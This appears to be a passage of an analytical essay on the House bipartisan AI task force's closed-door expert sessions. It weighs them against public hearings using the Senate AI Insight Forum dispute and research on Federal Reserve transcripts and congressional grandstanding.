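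These remarks come from a profile of Obernolte published as he was about to take on a larger role in AI policy. Colleagues who hoped to work with him had little reason to complain, and they credited the mood to his manner rather than to the closed doors. A chair could ignore seniority at a public hearing too, but keeping politics out would probably have been harder with cameras in the room.

### The case for public hearings

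A public hearing leaves a record that outsiders can check. If a company tells members that its product is safe, a competitor, a former employee or an academic can read the transcript and write in to object. Witnesses know this, so they have a reason to be accurate even when no member in the room could catch a mistake. After a closed session, outsiders can't correct errors because they don't know what members were told.

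Public hearings do not give everyone an equal chance to speak, though. *How Are Politicians Informed?* (Ban, Park and You, 2022) compiled data on 74,082 congressional hearings and 755,540 witnesses from 1960 to 2018. According to Mclaren's summary of that work in *Who Do Members of Congress Receive Information from When Making Policies?*, partisan incentives influence whom committees invite. The evenly split task force may have had less reason to favor one side's witnesses, but there is no public account of how it chose its guests.

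### The dispute over the Senate's forums

The closest thing to a public argument about closed AI sessions came in September 2023, when Schumer held his first AI Insight Forum. More than 60 senators came to hear guests such as Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Bill Gates. Only Schumer and the three senators who helped him lead the forums could question the speakers that morning, according to Axios' *Tech CEOs descend on Washington for AI forum* (2023).

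Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected to the secrecy and the silence. She argued that if technology billionaires wanted to lobby Congress, they could do it in public. "We have a forum for doing that. It's called a hearing," she said (Washington Examiner, *Schumer AI forum draws ire of Big Tech foes in the Senate*, 2023). At a hearing, senators can ask hard questions and sometimes put witnesses under oath. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, called the forum "the biggest gathering of monopolists since the Gilded Age" and was disappointed that it was not a real, public hearing (Confino, *As Musk and Zuckerberg visit the Senate to advise on AI policy*, 2023).

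Most of the senators who replied to the critics defended asking companies for their views, which is different from defending doing so in secret. Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, thought an exchange of ideas was fine. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, said that Congress should hear from everybody involved. Todd Young, an Indiana Republican who helped Schumer run the forums, challenged the critics to name someone missing from the guest list.

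Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican and another of the organizers, came closer to answering the objection. He said the forum would have more than 20 guests who competed with each other and held different views. Rivals in the same room can correct each other even if the public can't. But companies that compete for customers may all want light regulation, and then they have little reason to contradict each other about it.

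Schumer said that senators needed to hear from experts in such a technical field. He planned the forums so that experts would talk to each other while senators and their staff "just listen", according to VentureBeat's *Senate begins private AI meetings*. This is almost the opposite of Obernolte's reason, which was to get members to ask more questions. Axios (2023) reported that Schumer also told reporters later forums could be open to the public. DLA Piper still described the series as closed-door after it ended, so Schumer, like Obernolte, seems not to have followed through on openness.

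In June 2023, three months before Warren made her point about hearings, Schumer gave his best answer to it. He said that committees should continue to hold hearings but that "hearings won't be enough", because AI would have changed by the time Congress acted (Nextgov's *Schumer says 'don't count Congress out' when it comes to regulating AI* (2023)). The Senate kept holding hearings, and had held around a dozen on AI by the end of the week of the first forum, according to the Washington Examiner.

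This reply partly fits the House, whose committees also held public hearings on AI, including those on deepfakes and artists' likenesses. Warren's complaint about silent senators doesn't apply to the task force if its sessions went as Obernolte intended.

The reply answers the complaint about the record much less well. Nobody can learn from a committee's hearing on deepfakes what Sam Altman said at a roundtable, or whether the members believed him when they wrote their recommendations. The Senate's working group had the same problem but reduced it by publishing its guests' written statements.

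### Reactions to the task force itself

There is little sign of a similar dispute about the task force. *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024) collected fifteen responses from experts and advocacy groups within three days of the release, and none objects to closed sessions. The complaints are about the content. Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, found "few meaningful policy recommendations". Courtney Radsch of the Center for Journalism and Liberty was surprised that the task force had left competition policy to an appendix. Amina Fazlullah of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, thought the task force was too willing to wait for harm before acting.

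Fifteen responses are a small sample, and someone may have complained elsewhere. People asked about a long policy document also tend to talk about policy first. Another possible reason for the silence is that some likely critics had spoken to the task force themselves, including at least three of the fifteen: Maya Wiley, Damon Hewitt and Adam Thierer.

Wiley leads the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of more than 240 civil rights and other national organizations. In the coalition's *House Bipartisan AI Task Force Report Recognizes Need for AI Safeguards* (2024), she named herself, Hewitt and two others among the experts the task force had heard and said that the report's contents "are better for it". Hewitt's organization, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, also says that the panel he joined on civil rights and civil liberties informed the report.

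Neither Wiley nor Hewitt identifies a passage that changed. Hewitt was pleased that the report "underscores what we've been saying for years", which could mean that he persuaded the members or that staff already knew the argument. Both wanted more than they got. Wiley asked for regular testing and a ban on biased AI, and Hewitt for a comprehensive civil rights law on AI. If the panel influenced the report, it may have affected how the task force described the harms more than what it proposed to do about them.

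But Thierer, who had advised the task force on preemption, wrote that the report "completely punts" on the issue. Even Wiley's praise is better evidence for inviting civil rights groups than for meeting them in private, because she could have given the same advice at a public hearing.

### Research on private and public debate

The effect of privacy on a discussion is hard to test because closed meetings rarely leave transcripts. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, is an exception. Its Federal Open Market Committee sets interest rates in private. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes, and members believed that no tapes or transcripts were kept afterwards. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, they learned that typed transcripts still existed. The Fed soon agreed to publish them after five years, and members assumed it would do the same with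 future transcripts. Researchers can therefore compare what the same people said before and after they expected their words to be published.

Meade and Stasavage (2004) made this comparison in *Publicity of debate and the incentive to dissent* and found that members became more reluctant to voice disagreement about both interest rates and the likely direction of later policy.

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, followed 19 members through the four years on either side of the November 1993 change. After the change, when members discussed what to do about interest rates, each asked 29 percent fewer questions on average and made 16 percent fewer statements, but spoke 30 percent more words. They gave longer, more scripted speeches and conversed less. In the earlier part of each meeting, when they discussed the state of the economy, the number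 of questions did not clearly change.

Hansen and colleagues point out that the simple before-and-after comparison has problems, because the Fed began to edit the transcripts lightly after 1993, perhaps removing short interjections, and because the economy changed too. So they also compared newer members with experienced ones, reasoning that people with less established reputations have more reason to worry about how they look. Once they expected publication, the newer members used less dissenting language in the debate on interest rates. But they also cited more figures and covered more topics when discussing the economy, which suggests that they prepared better, and their colleagues became more likely to take up the subjects they raised. Hansen and colleagues conclude that this benefit was at least as important as the loss of dissent.

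The drop in questions is the best evidence for Obernolte's view. Alan Greenspan, then the Fed's chair, made nearly the same argument in 1993, telling a House committee that Fed policymakers needed to speak without fear that their "half-thought-through, but nonetheless potentially valuable, notions" would be published. If monetary policy specialists ask fewer questions when they expect the public to read them five years later, representatives might well ask fewer about an unfamiliar technology on live video.

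The result on dissent is harder to apply to Congress. Central bankers want other experts to think they are competent, so they may avoid dissenting alone. Representatives need votes, and their voters may like to see them attack the other party, so an audience could make them disagree more.

Ju Yeon Park, one of the three researchers who compiled the data on witnesses, studied this kind of behavior in *When Do Politicians Grandstand?* She analyzed more than a million statements that members made in 12,820 House hearings between 1997 and 2016. She had online workers compare pairs of paragraphs and pick the one with more grandstanding, by which she means taking positions, praising or attacking people, or asking questions meant to embarrass a witness. She then trained a statistical model on their choices and used it to score every statement from 0 to 100.

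When different parties controlled the House and the White House, as in 2024, the same member scored about 0.6 points higher in the minority party than in the majority. The difference rose to about 1.3 points when one party controlled both. These effects are small compared with the typical variation in a member's score over time, which was about 4.3 points.

Park argues that members grandstand when they have little power to make law, because speeches are then the best they can offer voters. She suggests that select committees without authority over bills might encourage grandstanding too, although she did not test this. The task force had no such authority either, so by this reasoning all 24 members would have been tempted to grandstand at its public hearings. It was also an election year, and Roll Call's *Why is Congress grandstanding?* (2021) reported Park's separate finding that members'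 vote share tends to rise when they grandstand more than they did in the previous Congress.

But all of Park's transcripts come from public hearings. They show that members make speeches there, some more than others, but can't show how much less the same members would do so in private.

Lewallen, Park and Theriault (2024), in *Grandstanding in congressional hearings is not just about winning elections*, found more grandstanding in hearings about problems than in hearings about solutions or how to implement them. Civil rights was among the subjects that attracted more of it. The task force could have used this distinction to decide which sessions to open. A public session on how AI might discriminate would have risked grandstanding, while one on the technical details of preemption would probably have been dull enough to attract little of it.

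### Did the closed doors produce the agreement?

Closed meetings can make a group look more united than it is. *Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006) mathematically models a committee of three experts who must choose between a change and the status quo. All three start out skeptical, then each forms a private opinion on the evidence. The public knows that competent experts tend to reach the same opinion. If the committee meets in private, its members can hide any disagreement and claim afterwards that they all thought alike.

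Secrecy can even distort the decision in this model. The three members were skeptical at first, so outsiders take a vote for change as a sign that all three found the evidence convincing. Members who care enough about their reputations may therefore choose change when only two of them favor it.

The first part applies to the task force better than the second. Members released a single text, and the public has no record of who objected to what. But they were not too eager for change, and if anything they erred towards caution. They were also politicians from rival parties, who do not lose their reputation for competence when they disagree.

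Swank and colleagues also predict that if such a committee is forced to meet in public, its real debate will move to informal meetings beforehand. They found the Fed's records from 1989 to 1997 broadly consistent with this. If the task force had held public hearings, its members would presumably still have bargained over the draft in private. The public would have seen what evidence they had, but not necessarily how they reached agreement.

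Public hearings do not prevent agreement between the parties either. In September 2023 Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a framework for AI regulation that would make developers register with an independent oversight board. Blumenthal, who led public hearings with executives from companies such as Microsoft and OpenAI, said their testimony had helped inform it. The framework was much bolder than anything in the task force's report, but two senators who both distrust large technology companies can agree more easily than 24 representatives can.

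Other factors could explain the cautious consensus even if the closed sessions had no effect. The task force was evenly split, so neither party could outvote the other. Its leaders wanted a bipartisan report, which gave Obernolte and Lieu each something close to a veto. Mike Johnson had told Fox News after the first meeting that he wanted no regulation that "stifles innovation", though he accepted some guardrails. As Speaker, he had great influence over which bills reached a vote, so members had little reason to spend months on proposals he would dislike.

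The election's effect on the agreement is harder to judge. Candidates may have preferred vague recommendations that no opponent could use against them. By the release date, Republicans had won control of the House, the Senate and the White House, so Democrats had reason to settle for what they could get, but Republicans also had less need to compromise.

The chair's own opinions are probably the best guide to what the report recommends. In March 2024, before most of the expert sessions, Obernolte already leaned towards regulating AI incrementally through existing regulators, as the task force recommended in December. One of his reasons, MeriTalk reported, was that the next big advance in AI would send the Europeans, with their single large law, "back to the drawing board". Committee chairs can strongly influence what looks like a collective view. The Fed's committee presents a united front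 even though its members often disagree, partly because its chair is unusually powerful, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025). Obernolte had much less formal power than a Fed chair, but he ran the meetings and collected the comments on the draft.

Lieu, by contrast, had called for a dedicated federal agency, staffed with experts, to regulate AI, as Law360 reported when the task force began. Obernolte had treated that idea as an open question in September 2023. By the end of 2024, Lieu had signed a report that favored existing regulators.

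The experts may have changed Lieu's mind, in which case the closed sessions did what Obernolte hoped they would. Greenspan claimed in 1993 that private discussion changed the minds of many members of his committee, and people find it easier to abandon a position when nobody outside the room is watching. Or Lieu may have decided that a Republican House would never create an agency and that he could get more by conceding the point, in which case the closed sessions made little difference. A transcript would have helped to determine which explanation is right.
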